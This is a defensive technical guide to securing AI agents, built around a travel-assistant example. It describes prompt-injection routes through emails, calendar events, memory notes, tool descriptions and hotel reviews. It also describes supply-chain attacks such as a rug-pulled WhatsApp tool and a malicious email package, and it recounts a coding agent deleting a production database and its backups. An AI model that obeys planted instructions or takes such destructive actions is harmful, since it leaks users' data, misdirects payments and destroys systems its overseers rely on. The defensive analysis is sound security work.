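An employee might ask an agent to book the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon that arrives before noon on the 12th, unless the conference has moved. The scope in the agent's token is "create booking", which would also permit a first-class ticket to Sydney. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows tighter limits by letting a request include structured details such as a route, a date and a maximum price. These details can't easily express "cheapest", which depends on the search results, or "unless the conference has moved", which depends on the agent reading the mail correctly.

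Something also has to turn the employee's sentence into those details. If the model does this, an attacker who hijacks it can choose the details, and the signed token will enforce them. It is safer for the harness to take the date and price limit from a form the employee filled in, or to show the employee the final details on a page the model can't alter.

That page only helps if the employee reads it. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals flood someone's phone with login prompts until the person approves one. If users approve an agent's requests the same way, the log will contain a person's approval for every action, even if no one considered them.

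Finer permissions can burden employees with more consent screens if the system asks about each flight, hotel and payment separately. Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one requires no new consent, so a team can narrow the tokens passed between its own systems without asking the employee again. It should ask only when the agent needs a permission the employee has not yet granted. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned set of actions in advance.

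NIST notes that an agent that can ask users for input, such as through the elicitation feature of the Model Context Protocol, can also ask for their passwords. If an employee complies, the agent can log in as that employee instead of using the permissions delegated to it.

Short-lived tokens make long tasks harder. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to watch a fare for three weeks and buy when it drops below 200 euros. With one-hour tokens, the harness has to renew its access about 500 times. If it can't renew, the task stops overnight, possibly between holding a seat and paying for it. If the team issues a three-week token instead, it has recreated the long-lived credential that NIST warns against. A refresh token is better, but it is also a long-lived secret, and anyone who steals it may be able to keep renewing access until the company notices.

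The employee might also leave the company during those three weeks, or their manager might cancel the trip. The authorisation server can detect such changes at renewal, but only if it checks the employee's current status before issuing another token. In a white paper on identity for agents, lead editor South counts delegated authority among the complex long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise.

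For the fare watch, the team can avoid most of the trouble by separating permission to search from permission to pay. Searching fares needs no access to private data, so the assistant can hold the search permission for three weeks at little risk. When the price drops, the harness can ask the employee to approve a single payment of up to 200 euros, with the approval expiring within the hour. The employee may miss a cheap fare while asleep. If that matters more to them than the risk of granting permission early, they can approve the payment in advance, with the same limit and an end date.

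## Keeping untrusted content from steering actions

Permissions limit what a hijacked agent can do, but within those limits a stranger's email can still influence which flight the travel assistant books and whom it pays. Developers can try to make the model ignore planted text, or they can design the system so that a hijacked model can't do much harm. The evidence favours starting with system design and adding filters as an extra layer.

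### Why marking the data isn't enough

When the assistant reads an email, the model receives the standing instructions, the user's request and the email as one sequence of tokens. The harness can put markers around the email, and developers can train the model to give marked text less authority. David C describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that inherently lacks it.

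The model can't ignore marked text either, because the assistant needs the conference dates in the email. Some legitimate content is phrased as an instruction, such as a request to register by Friday. The model has to determine which sentences to act on, and it sometimes makes mistakes. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, the computer scientist Florian Tramèr says that models have become better at telling instructions from data but are still far from reliable.

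ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend a clear instruction hierarchy, usually with the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in outside content. They also recommend that agents consider how trustworthy each source is, and that filters look for malicious instructions. For the travel assistant, the company's travel policy might rank above an airline's website, and the website above a stranger's email.

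Teams can easily assign these trust levels wrongly, because a source is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy person who can write to it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that other people can create events even in a user's own calendar and hide instructions in the descriptions. They suggest that a booking assistant should retrieve free time slots without the event descriptions, which takes little work if the team decides it early.

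David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction, and against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. Adaptive attacks, which change in response to a defence, have beaten many published filters. The six agencies say only that strong input controls can partly reduce common risks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine defences using more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only one defence, which used ordinary code to check each response before the user received it, prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. However, code can recognise a known secret much more easily than an unwanted action, such as a hotel booking, so an output check alone would probably not protect an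 agent's actions.

Companies that sell agents support David C's view that injection may never be fully fixed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in December 2025. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. David C suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

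### How a 1% failure rate adds up

Suppose planted text gets past the defences 1% of the time. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, and the attacker could also send one email to 100 employees who all use the same assistant.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, argues that a defence that works 99% of the time is not good enough. If protection against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, he says, nothing people do online with databases would be safe. He wants a fix that works every time when developers apply it correctly.

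A test of Claude Opus 4.5 by the security firm Gray Swan shows that real prompt injection attempts are not independent. The measured figures are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Attempts | Measured success | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap probably arises because some scenarios resist almost every attack while others give way quickly. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to an agent's weakest point, which is where a real attacker would concentrate. However, David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine their text, so a team that monitors failed tool calls may notice an attack before it succeeds.

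A filter that stops 99% of attacks is worth adding to an assistant that only suggests hotels, but it is not a good reason to give that assistant a payment card.

### What tests of recent systems found

Developers have quickly reduced how often these attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent using Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time before safeguards took effect. The Decoder reports that none succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. That result applies to Anthropic's own software, so safeguards around the model may explain part of the improvement. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

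Persistent attackers still get through. The most robust model tested in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% when the attacker used its full budget. These results don't contradict the zero for Opus 5, because the attackers, tasks and budgets differed.

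The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with planted text whose goal resembled the user's task. In its example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on notes, and an attacker plants an instruction in the notes to give the starting time as 11 a.m. instead of 10. The result still looks like a proper announcement. With three attempts per task, such attacks succeeded more often than conventional ones against every model.

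Even against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, attacks that aimed for a plausible but incorrect answer succeeded in 36.7% of language tasks, compared with 3.2% for conventional attacks. A travel assistant that refuses to send money to a stranger might therefore still follow a planted instruction to book a later flight on the right route.

An agent's environment can matter as much as its model. VentureBeat reports that in a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts to steer Claude Opus 4.6 with untrusted content failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. This is a reason to connect the travel assistant directly to a booking service instead of letting it click through websites.

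Tests of a complete harness can be more informative than tests of a model alone, but their results depend on how the testers score each run. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), the attacker fully succeeded in 5.6% of 14,560 runs under one scoring method and 5.3% under another. The two methods differed much more on partial success, at 2.0% and 7.3%.

Comparisons between developers are harder still. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which VentureBeat says covers known attacks on one surface, while Anthropic's browser test used an attacker that adapted in real time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution about its own comparisons because Gray Swan had trained the attacking system against Claude models. A team choosing a model should find out how many attempts the attacker had, whether it could adapt and which safeguards were active, but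 should still assume that some attack will eventually succeed.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues base their designs on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. David C cites a simpler version from an online discussion, that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. While the travel assistant reads a stranger's email, it should be able to do only what the company would let the stranger do.

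Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a check that a team can apply to a diagram. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check.

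The travel assistant has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, has access to private mail and a card, and makes bookings. The team could remove any one of the three.

| Property to remove | Change to the assistant | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only messages from trusted colleagues | Dates that appear only in the organiser's email |
| Private data and sensitive systems | It searches public fares without the mailbox or the card | The user has to enter the dates and pay |
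| Unsupervised action | It proposes bookings, and the user confirms each one | Time, and the ability to leave it running |

Meta also uses a travel assistant as an example and chooses the last option. The user confirms every reservation or deposit, and the assistant may visit only web addresses that trusted sources return, not addresses it constructs itself. This restriction matters because an agent can leak private data by opening a link that contains it. The user's approval is the last barrier in this design, and Meta acknowledges that it fails if the user confirms without thinking.

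An agent can sometimes switch between permitted combinations within a session. For example, it could research hotels on the open web and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal files. Any planted text would still be in its context, but the agent could no longer send the files anywhere.

The rule is useful because a team can apply it in minutes, before writing any code, but it is coarse. An agent that can read untrusted text and private data but can't act may still give the user a false answer, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover such lower-consequence outcomes or an agent's own mistakes. The rule also includes no guidance on building a useful agent that needs all three properties and has to run without constant approval.

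### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that allow an agent to handle untrusted content while limiting what that content can affect.

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from preset actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change the inputs to those calls |
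| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model reads outside content and another uses the tools | Falsify the information that the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which then processes the outside content | Falsify values in the program |
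| Context-minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Affect the initial request, but not the final answer directly |

The last pattern is mainly for cases where the user may be the attacker, such as a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

In plan-then-execute, the travel assistant might respond to a request by planning to search the mailbox for the conference, look up flights, hold a seat and ask the user to pay. It opens mail only after making the plan. The harness blocks any call that isn't in the plan, so if an email contains instructions to forward the user's passport details, the assistant can't follow them because the plan has no step for sending email.

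The attacker can still change the inputs to the planned actions. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss. Text planted in the calendar can't add another action or change the recipient, because the boss's address is already in the plan, but it can rewrite the body of the email. Broad tools weaken the protection further. Even if a plan uses only "find" and "move" commands, planted text can make the agent find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

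Planning in advance also takes away some of the flexibility that makes an agent better than a fixed workflow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think the loss is small for most email and calendar tasks, because outside data should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. The loss is greater for an agent that queries a database, since it can no longer use the results to decide whether it needs another query. A plan can include branches, such as searching for flights with one stop if there is no direct flight, but someone has to anticipate them.

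The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads outside content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

For the conference trip, the privileged model prompts the quarantined model to find the city and dates in the mailbox. The harness stores the answers under labels such as CITY and ARRIVAL. The privileged model then writes a flight search that refers to the labels, and the harness inserts the values when it runs the search. Instructions in the email reach only the quarantined model, which can't act on them.

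The harness can require the city to be on a list of airports and the date to fall within the next year, but an attacker can still make the quarantined model return the wrong city. The harness can't check a drafted email reply this way. The draft could contain private information or instructions aimed at a colleague's assistant, even though the privileged model never sees it.

The split also depends on the privileged model reading only trusted text. *PACE* (2026) concerns systems where the planning model also reads tool descriptions that an attacker may have written.

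Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns and building agents for particular applications. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

### CaMeL and the cost of tracking data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds tracking to the two-model design. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever it needs to extract information from outside content.

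The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, the inputs and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy for the travel assistant could allow a payment only if the payee's account number came from the company's supplier list. If the quarantined model took the number from an email, the tag would show this and the interpreter would block the payment, whether or not the email looked suspicious.

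Developers of competing systems have rerun CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated tasks such as banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports results for two models on the banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for the whole benchmark.

| Rerun | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
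| *The LLMbda Calculus*, policies off | 5 of 622 | 67% and 71% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, policies on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% with both models |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97, or 30% |

CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another competing defence, reports that tasks took an average of 81.7 seconds with CaMeL and 6.31 seconds without any defence.

Competitors have a reason to present CaMeL unfavourably, and their set-ups may have affected the results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model must write code to process a tool's output before it sees that output, so developers must describe each tool's output format in advance. This is a small, one-time job, but without it the agent completes fewer tasks. Schmidt Sciences, which funded Tramèr's work on CaMeL, says the system could handle most of its intended tasks.

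The banking results suggest that the split between models provides most of the protection, while the policies cause most of the lost tasks. Even with the policies off, fewer than 1% of the completed attack runs succeeded. In about two-thirds of the task and attack combinations, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in the plan. However, these attacks were fixed. An attacker who knew the design would target the inputs to planned actions, which is where the policies matter.

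Better policies may recover much of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* also presents Randori, an agent whose planning model can approve certain uses of outside data before seeing any of that data. Randori completed 65–75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Data tracking can't prevent this without blocking the task, because the user has made the payment depend on what is in the file. A user who tells the travel assistant to follow any instructions in the organiser's email creates the same problem.

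CaMeL's policies also examine only one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that any security incident must end with someone resolving it or passing it on. Their extension checks such rules against the whole plan before the agent runs it. In the travel assistant, it could reject a plan that holds a seat but might finish without paying for it or releasing it.

Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect in this way. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a complete plan, with branches for things like cookie notices, without seeing the screen. The average plan had 213 lines, compared with 52 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and the agent retained at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to send the agent down a branch that was already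 in the plan. Policies help little because "click" doesn't have a fixed meaning the way a tool called "send money" does.

### Planted text that survives the session

An agent's memory can carry an attack from one session to another. Suppose the assistant reads a malicious email on Monday and saves a note that the user prefers a certain travel agency. On Thursday, the user asks it to book a hotel, and it can use the card without approval. This session breaks the Rule of Two even though it includes no email, because the saved note is untrusted input. The assistant may follow the note and pay a fraudulent agency.

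The security company Tenable found two similar routes into Google's Gemini products. An attacker could plant text in a log entry that Gemini Cloud Assist later summarised, or plant a query in the victim's search history that Gemini's search personalisation later interpreted. Tenable considers these routes more persistent and harder to detect than text hidden on a web page. As with attacks through notes that an agent writes for itself, the attacker plants the text some time before Gemini reads it.

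ASD's ACSC and its partners list memory among the sources that expand the attack surface, so the trust levels they recommend should also apply to stored notes. The harness can record the source of each note and treat anything from an email as untrusted in every later session. It can also restrict what it saves, for example by limiting a seat preference to one of three options and requiring the user's confirmation before saving a new preferred supplier.

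Recording the source of each note from the start takes little work. If the team starts a year later, it will already have thousands of notes of unknown origin and may have to delete them all. If it has recorded the sources, it can delete only the notes that came from a malicious email.

### Filters and structure in the frameworks

ASD's ACSC and its partners ask for both filters and structural measures, but spread the advice across several parts of their guidance. Injection filters appear under input management, the instruction hierarchy under controlled context, explicit control flows under oversight, and the separate roles of orchestrator, reader and actuator under third-party components. A team that looks only for advice on injection could install a filter and miss the structural measures.

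The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, had been clearer five months earlier. In an article for the centre, David C prioritises safeguards that don't depend on a language model over attempts to keep malicious content out, and refers designers to CaMeL and the design patterns.

The Singapore framework favours limits set in code, which also supports a structural defence. However, its advice on tool access restricts what an agent can do without separating the model that reads untrusted content from the model that acts. OWASP's list mainly names threats, and neither NIST's AI RMF nor the EU AI Act requires that separation.

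The most detailed structural advice therefore comes from Meta and research papers. A team can follow this advice now, but an auditor has no basis for requiring it unless the company adopts it as an internal rule or a customer writes it into a contract.

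## Choosing and connecting external tools

Separating the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text works only if an attacker can't write anything the planning model reads. Tool descriptions are easy to overlook, but outside companies often write them, and the harness usually puts them straight into the planning model's context. A team that connects a new tool therefore both trusts the supplier's code and lets the supplier influence the agent's decisions.

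### From discovery to use

Suppose the team wants to add hotel search to the travel assistant and finds a company that offers it as a ready-made tool. The harness first needs a way to find the tool. In the simplest design, a developer adds the tool's address to a configuration file. Some agents can also search a directory while running and connect to whichever tool seems to fit the task. This is more flexible, but the model then chooses the supplier without a developer's review.

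The harness next requests the tool's description and adds it to the context. The description might contain the name "search_hotels", a sentence about what the tool does, and the inputs it needs, such as a city, two dates and a maximum price. The model normally has no other information about the tool and can't inspect its code, so it may choose a tool that secretly copies every search to a third party as readily as one that doesn't.

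A request for a room in Lisbon then goes through the same loop as a mailbox search, except that the supplier's software finds the rooms and returns the list. Before sending the request, the harness should check that the inputs have the right form and that the assistant is allowed to make the call. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the agent's monitoring boundary. The team's log can show what the assistant sent and received, but not what the supplier did with the request.

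### What the Model Context Protocol covers

Before there was a common standard, developers often had to write a separate connection for each combination of agent and tool. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to avoid this, and transferred it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

MCP has three main parts. The host is the application that contains the agent, such as the travel assistant. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on the supplier's systems. A client runs inside the host and manages the connection to one server. It requests the list of tools, receives their names, descriptions and input formats, and sends the tool calls. A server can also offer data and ready-made prompts, and can notify the client when the list of tools changes.

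Authorisation is optional in the November 2025 version of the specification. Remote servers that use it follow OAuth, with access tokens that specify the server they are for. A server must reject tokens meant for another service and must not forward the client's token to services it calls. Local servers normally take their credentials from the computer they run on, often as an API key in a configuration file, so they still have the weaknesses of such keys. The specification changes regularly, so a team should check which version its harness and each server support.

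These rules protect the connection, but a malicious server can follow all of them. Under MCP, the implementer decides which servers to trust, what each user may do with a tool, what to log and what to do when a description changes. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse tool calls, but the protocol can't enforce this. A server can also label a tool as read-only, but that label is only the supplier's claim, so the harness should not skip a check because of it unless the team already trusts the server.

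### Checking a tool and its supplier

OWASP covers compromised tools under Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. The joint guidance describes in more detail how these tools reach an agent and recommends controls for each route.

An attacker can publish a tool under a legitimate company's name or a similar one, which the six agencies call squatting. A developer in a hurry might install it, and an agent that searches for its own tools might select it without anyone noticing. The agencies recommend verifying that each component comes from a trusted source and keeping a registry of trusted components. For the travel assistant, the registry could be a short file that lists each tool, its publisher, its address and the person who approved it. A listing in a public directory is a poor substitute for this verification, because the directory's operator may not have reviewed the code.

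A tool's description can also mislead even when its name is accurate. The agencies warn that models more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A supplier might describe its hotel search as "the most accurate source, always use this first", and the assistant might then ignore a cheaper competitor. Even honest companies have a commercial reason to write this way, so a team should expect the problem from suppliers it trusts too.

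The agencies recommend describing tools in a consistent format that avoids persuasive language. The simplest way to do this is for the team to write its own description of each tool and have the harness show the model that version instead of the supplier's. This also removes any instructions that the supplier, or someone who has hacked the supplier, put in the text. However, the team has to update its description whenever the tool gains a new input.

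### When an approved tool changes

A tool that passes a careful review can later become dangerous. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a demonstration that the security company Invariant Labs published in April 2025. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate WhatsApp server and to a malicious one disguised as a "random fact of the day" tool. The malicious server first provided a harmless description, then replaced it with one containing instructions to send conversations to the attacker's phone number.

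A malicious tool's description led the agent to send the user's message history through the legitimate WhatsApp tool, so the user never had to approve the malicious tool. The attack was possible because the model read both tools' descriptions in the same context, where text from one supplier could change how it used another supplier's tool. A trivial add-on can therefore put a sensitive tool at risk, and the safest response is not to connect the add-on to the same agent.

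A real case followed in September 2025. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a mail delivery service, but its publisher had no connection with that company. According to Koi Security, which discovered the problem, the first fifteen versions worked normally, but the next added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. An agent that installed the update would have started leaking mail even though its model and instructions had not changed.

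The agencies recommend an allow list of approved tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies. A harness that pins a version keeps using that approved release until someone approves another. A harness can also store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text of each approved tool description, and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. The two attacks show why a team needs more than one of these controls.

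| Control | Invariant's demonstration | The email package |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of verified publishers | Helps if the team rejects unknown publishers | Helps, because the publisher was not Postmark |
| Pinned version | May not help, since one version can show two descriptions | Keeps a team on a harmless version |
| Fingerprint of the description | Blocks the tool when the text changes | Doesn't help if only the code changes |
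| Harness limits on recipients | Blocks messages to the attacker's number | Doesn't help, because the package adds the copy after the harness's check |

Pinning delays security fixes as well as malicious changes. The agencies want components to be both verified and up to date, so someone has to review new versions promptly. The team often can't pin anything on a remote server, since the supplier can replace the code at any time. That is a reason to run sensitive tools locally, or at least to get the supplier to agree to announce changes.

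Permissions need review as well. The ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026), an update to the Australian government's catalogue of security controls, includes a six-monthly review of application permissions. It also covers central logging of the consents and tokens that users give to third-party applications through OAuth. The log would help an organisation find every employee who had connected a compromised hotel tool. A supplier could change that tool overnight, long before the next review, so the review should supplement automatic checks.

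### Run-time packages and tool results

Some tools download additional packages at startup or while running. A team might review version 2.1 of the hotel tool in March and still run different code in April because a dependency has changed. The agencies list this as a source of untrusted code.

They refer buyers to US guidance on the software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of a program's components. If researchers find a malicious library, a team with inventories can look up which of its tools contain it. An inventory does not show that any component is safe, and it goes out of date as soon as the tool downloads something new. Building the tool once with fixed versions of all its dependencies, and blocking further downloads while it runs, gives stronger protection.

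Configuration files can pose a similar risk. SmarterArticles cites a July 2026 report from the security company Check Point, which found attackers planting malicious files that agents load and trust across sessions. An inventory of software packages may not include configuration files. The team should review changes to these files as carefully as changes to code, and the agent should not be able to edit them.

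Even a trustworthy tool can return malicious text. The hotel search might include guest reviews, and a guest could use one to instruct AI assistants to recommend a particular hotel or email the user's itinerary to the front desk. The agencies say tools can send "potentially arbitrary instructions" back to the model, and they recommend validating tool responses. For hotel search, the harness could accept only a name from a known list, a price, a rating and an availability date. If the user wants a summary of the reviews, a model without tools can produce it, as in the dual LLM pattern.

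This kind of validation is easy when the result has a fixed format but hard when the user needs free text. A team can often avoid the problem by choosing a supplier that returns prices and reviews separately. Check Point recorded a roughly fivefold rise in detected indirect injections between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but indirect injections are common enough that a team should test each new tool with them.

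### What the harness should enforce

Australian guidance has moved towards harnesses, the software around AI models. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the parent agency of ASD's ACSC, published an update on how harnesses affect cyber security as models become more capable.

In September, ASD published guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk in agentic systems. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reported that the agency urges putting controls in the harness. This goes further than the joint guidance, which doesn't rank harness controls above filters.

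Heaton (2026) reports in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim guidance in August telling organisations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features. The centre plans to replace it with formal guidance.

In *Agent harness engineering*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Shaket (2026) suggests that capabilities can move into the model as models improve, but permissions, sandboxing and policy must remain in the infrastructure. For the travel assistant, the model can select a hotel that suits the user, while the harness controls whether the assistant may book it.

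The harness usually enforces these rules when it receives a tool call. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports advice that default-deny at this point is the most critical pattern for securing agents. Default-deny means the harness refuses every call that no rule allows. A policy engine, such as Cedar or Open Policy Agent, can serve as the central policy decision point that the joint guidance recommends.

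The travel assistant might have one rule that allows any hotel search and another that allows a booking below 200 euros a night on the dates of an approved trip. If the supplier's server adds a tool that exports the customer's past bookings, the harness blocks calls to it because no rule allows them. With a deny list, someone would have to notice the new tool and block it before the model used it.

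Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) divides the work of securing agents among companies. The forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, expects model developers to keep improving defences against injection. It says deployers can use established controls such as sandboxes, least-privilege access and validation of inputs and outputs. It treats suppliers of tools and harnesses as a separate group. A team that buys a harness should therefore find out which checks the product performs and which the team has to add, because each company may otherwise assume that another is responsible for them.

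*EvoSafeHarness* (Xiao, 2026) suggests that harness controls can be effective without making an agent much less useful, if developers adapt them to the job. It tests a system that automatically writes a safety harness for a particular model and field of work, combining a policy in ordinary language with executable code. On one set of tests, the harness reduced the average attack success rate from 45.6% to 10.0%, while the agents' usefulness fell by 3.3 percentage points. On the AgentDojo benchmark, no attack succeeded and the agents achieved 82.8% utility, twice CaMeL's score.

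The figures don't separate the effect of the code from that of the written policy. In another test, attackers could refine their attempts up to 16 times, and the average success rate stayed below 20%. The study also found that a harness strict enough for one model may block too much with another, so a team should retest its rules when it changes models, even if every tool stays the same.

### Broad tools and narrow tools

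How much a harness can enforce depends on how the team defines each tool. For example, if a customer-support agent for an online shop needs to issue refunds, the team could give it a tool that runs any command on the shop's server, or one that refunds up to $50 on a given order.

| | "Run any command" | "Refund order N up to $50" |
|---|---|---|
| Work before launch | Little, because one tool covers every task | Code and tests for each operation |
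| What the harness can check | The text of a command, whose effects can be hard to predict | An order number and an amount |
| Damage if someone hijacks the agent | Anything the server account can do | Unwanted refunds within the limits |
| Handling an unexpected request | The agent can try to work out a solution | A person handles it, or the team builds another tool |
| Later costs | Isolation, close monitoring and recovery from mistakes | Maintenance of more tools and descriptions |

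A broad tool is hard to make safe with filters. If the harness blocks the usual command for deleting files, the model can write a short script that deletes them another way. It may do this even when no attacker is involved, because the script seems the quickest way to finish its task.

*Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) recounts a company founder's report from April that a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. A tool that couldn't delete databases would have prevented this loss whatever action the model chose. Keeping the backups where the agent's credentials couldn't reach them, as the advice in Help Net Security recommends, would have made recovery possible.

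A narrow tool is safe only if its code enforces the right limits. The refund tool should look up the order itself, check that the customer has paid, and return the money only to the original payment method. It also has to add up earlier refunds on the same order, or three $50 refunds could return $150. Even then, an attacker who hijacks the agent could refund 1,000 orders at $50 each and cost the shop $50,000, so the tool also needs a daily limit. The team might set it at $1,000 and let a manager raise it during a product recall.

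Having too many narrow tools can also cause problems, because fifty descriptions take up space in the context and make the model more likely to pick the wrong tool. If the tools don't cover a common request, staff may ask for a temporary general command tool, which removes most of the protection that narrow tools provide. It makes sense to start with tools for the few operations customers request most often and pass other requests to a person.

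Broad tools are still reasonable for some work. A coding agent has to run programs that nobody has written yet, so a fixed list of operations would make it nearly useless. The team can give it a general command tool inside a sandbox that holds a copy of the code and no production credentials. The agent can break the copy without affecting the original code, and it submits its changes for review through a separate, narrow tool.

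A team that doesn't yet know which operations its support agent needs can let the agent run commands against a copy of the shop with invented customers and record what it does over a few hundred requests. The team can then build narrow tools for the operations that recur, so the general command tool never needs access to the real shop.

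## Placing human approval

A support agent that passes large refunds to a manager needs a reliable way to stop and ask for approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners treat such approval as one form of human oversight, alongside live monitoring that lets a person interrupt the agent and later audits with a way to reverse its actions. The travel assistant's user could approve a payment before it is made, stop the assistant when it starts searching for hotels in the wrong city, or review last month's bookings. Interruption only works if someone is watching and reacts in time, and although an audit can find a wrong payment, the money may not be recoverable.

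Both the agencies and MDDI hold people accountable for what an agent does. Under the agencies' rule, designers or operators, never the agent, decide when approval is necessary. This matters because a hijacked or overconfident model could judge its own action harmless. The agent may still ask extra questions. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

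### Designing the checkpoint

IMDA recommends checkpoints for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can add their own limits. The travel assistant's harness might therefore stop for every payment and for any fare more than twice the usual price on that route.

IMDA wants approval requests to be short and to make the risk clear, but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

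A payment request from the travel assistant could show the following:

| Information | Example | Where the harness gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action | Buy one ticket to Lisbon for 12 May | The pending tool call |
| Recipient | The airline, an approved supplier | The pending call, checked against the company's supplier list |
| Amount | 480 euros | The pending tool call |
| Source of the request | The user's message on Monday; dates from the organiser's email | The harness's own log |
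| User's instructions | "Direct flight, arriving before noon" | The original message, word for word |
| Reversibility | No refund after payment | The booking service's fare rules |

The harness should assemble this information itself, because a hijacked model could describe a payment to a stranger as a hotel deposit. IMDA warns that even a model's displayed reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, adds plain-language explanations to complex commands. The agent seems to write these explanations, since IMDA's sample is in the first person. They help users who can't read the command, but they should appear separately from the facts the harness has verified.

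An approval should cover only the details shown on the screen when the user gave it. If the price or the account number changes afterwards, the harness has to ask again. Similarly, CodeBuddy asks again if a later version of a permanently approved command contains something suspicious.

The harness must not treat a missing reply as approval. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when the approver is unreachable, or when the organisation has no approval policy for that action. The travel assistant could let its approval request expire after 30 minutes, then release the seat and tell the user.

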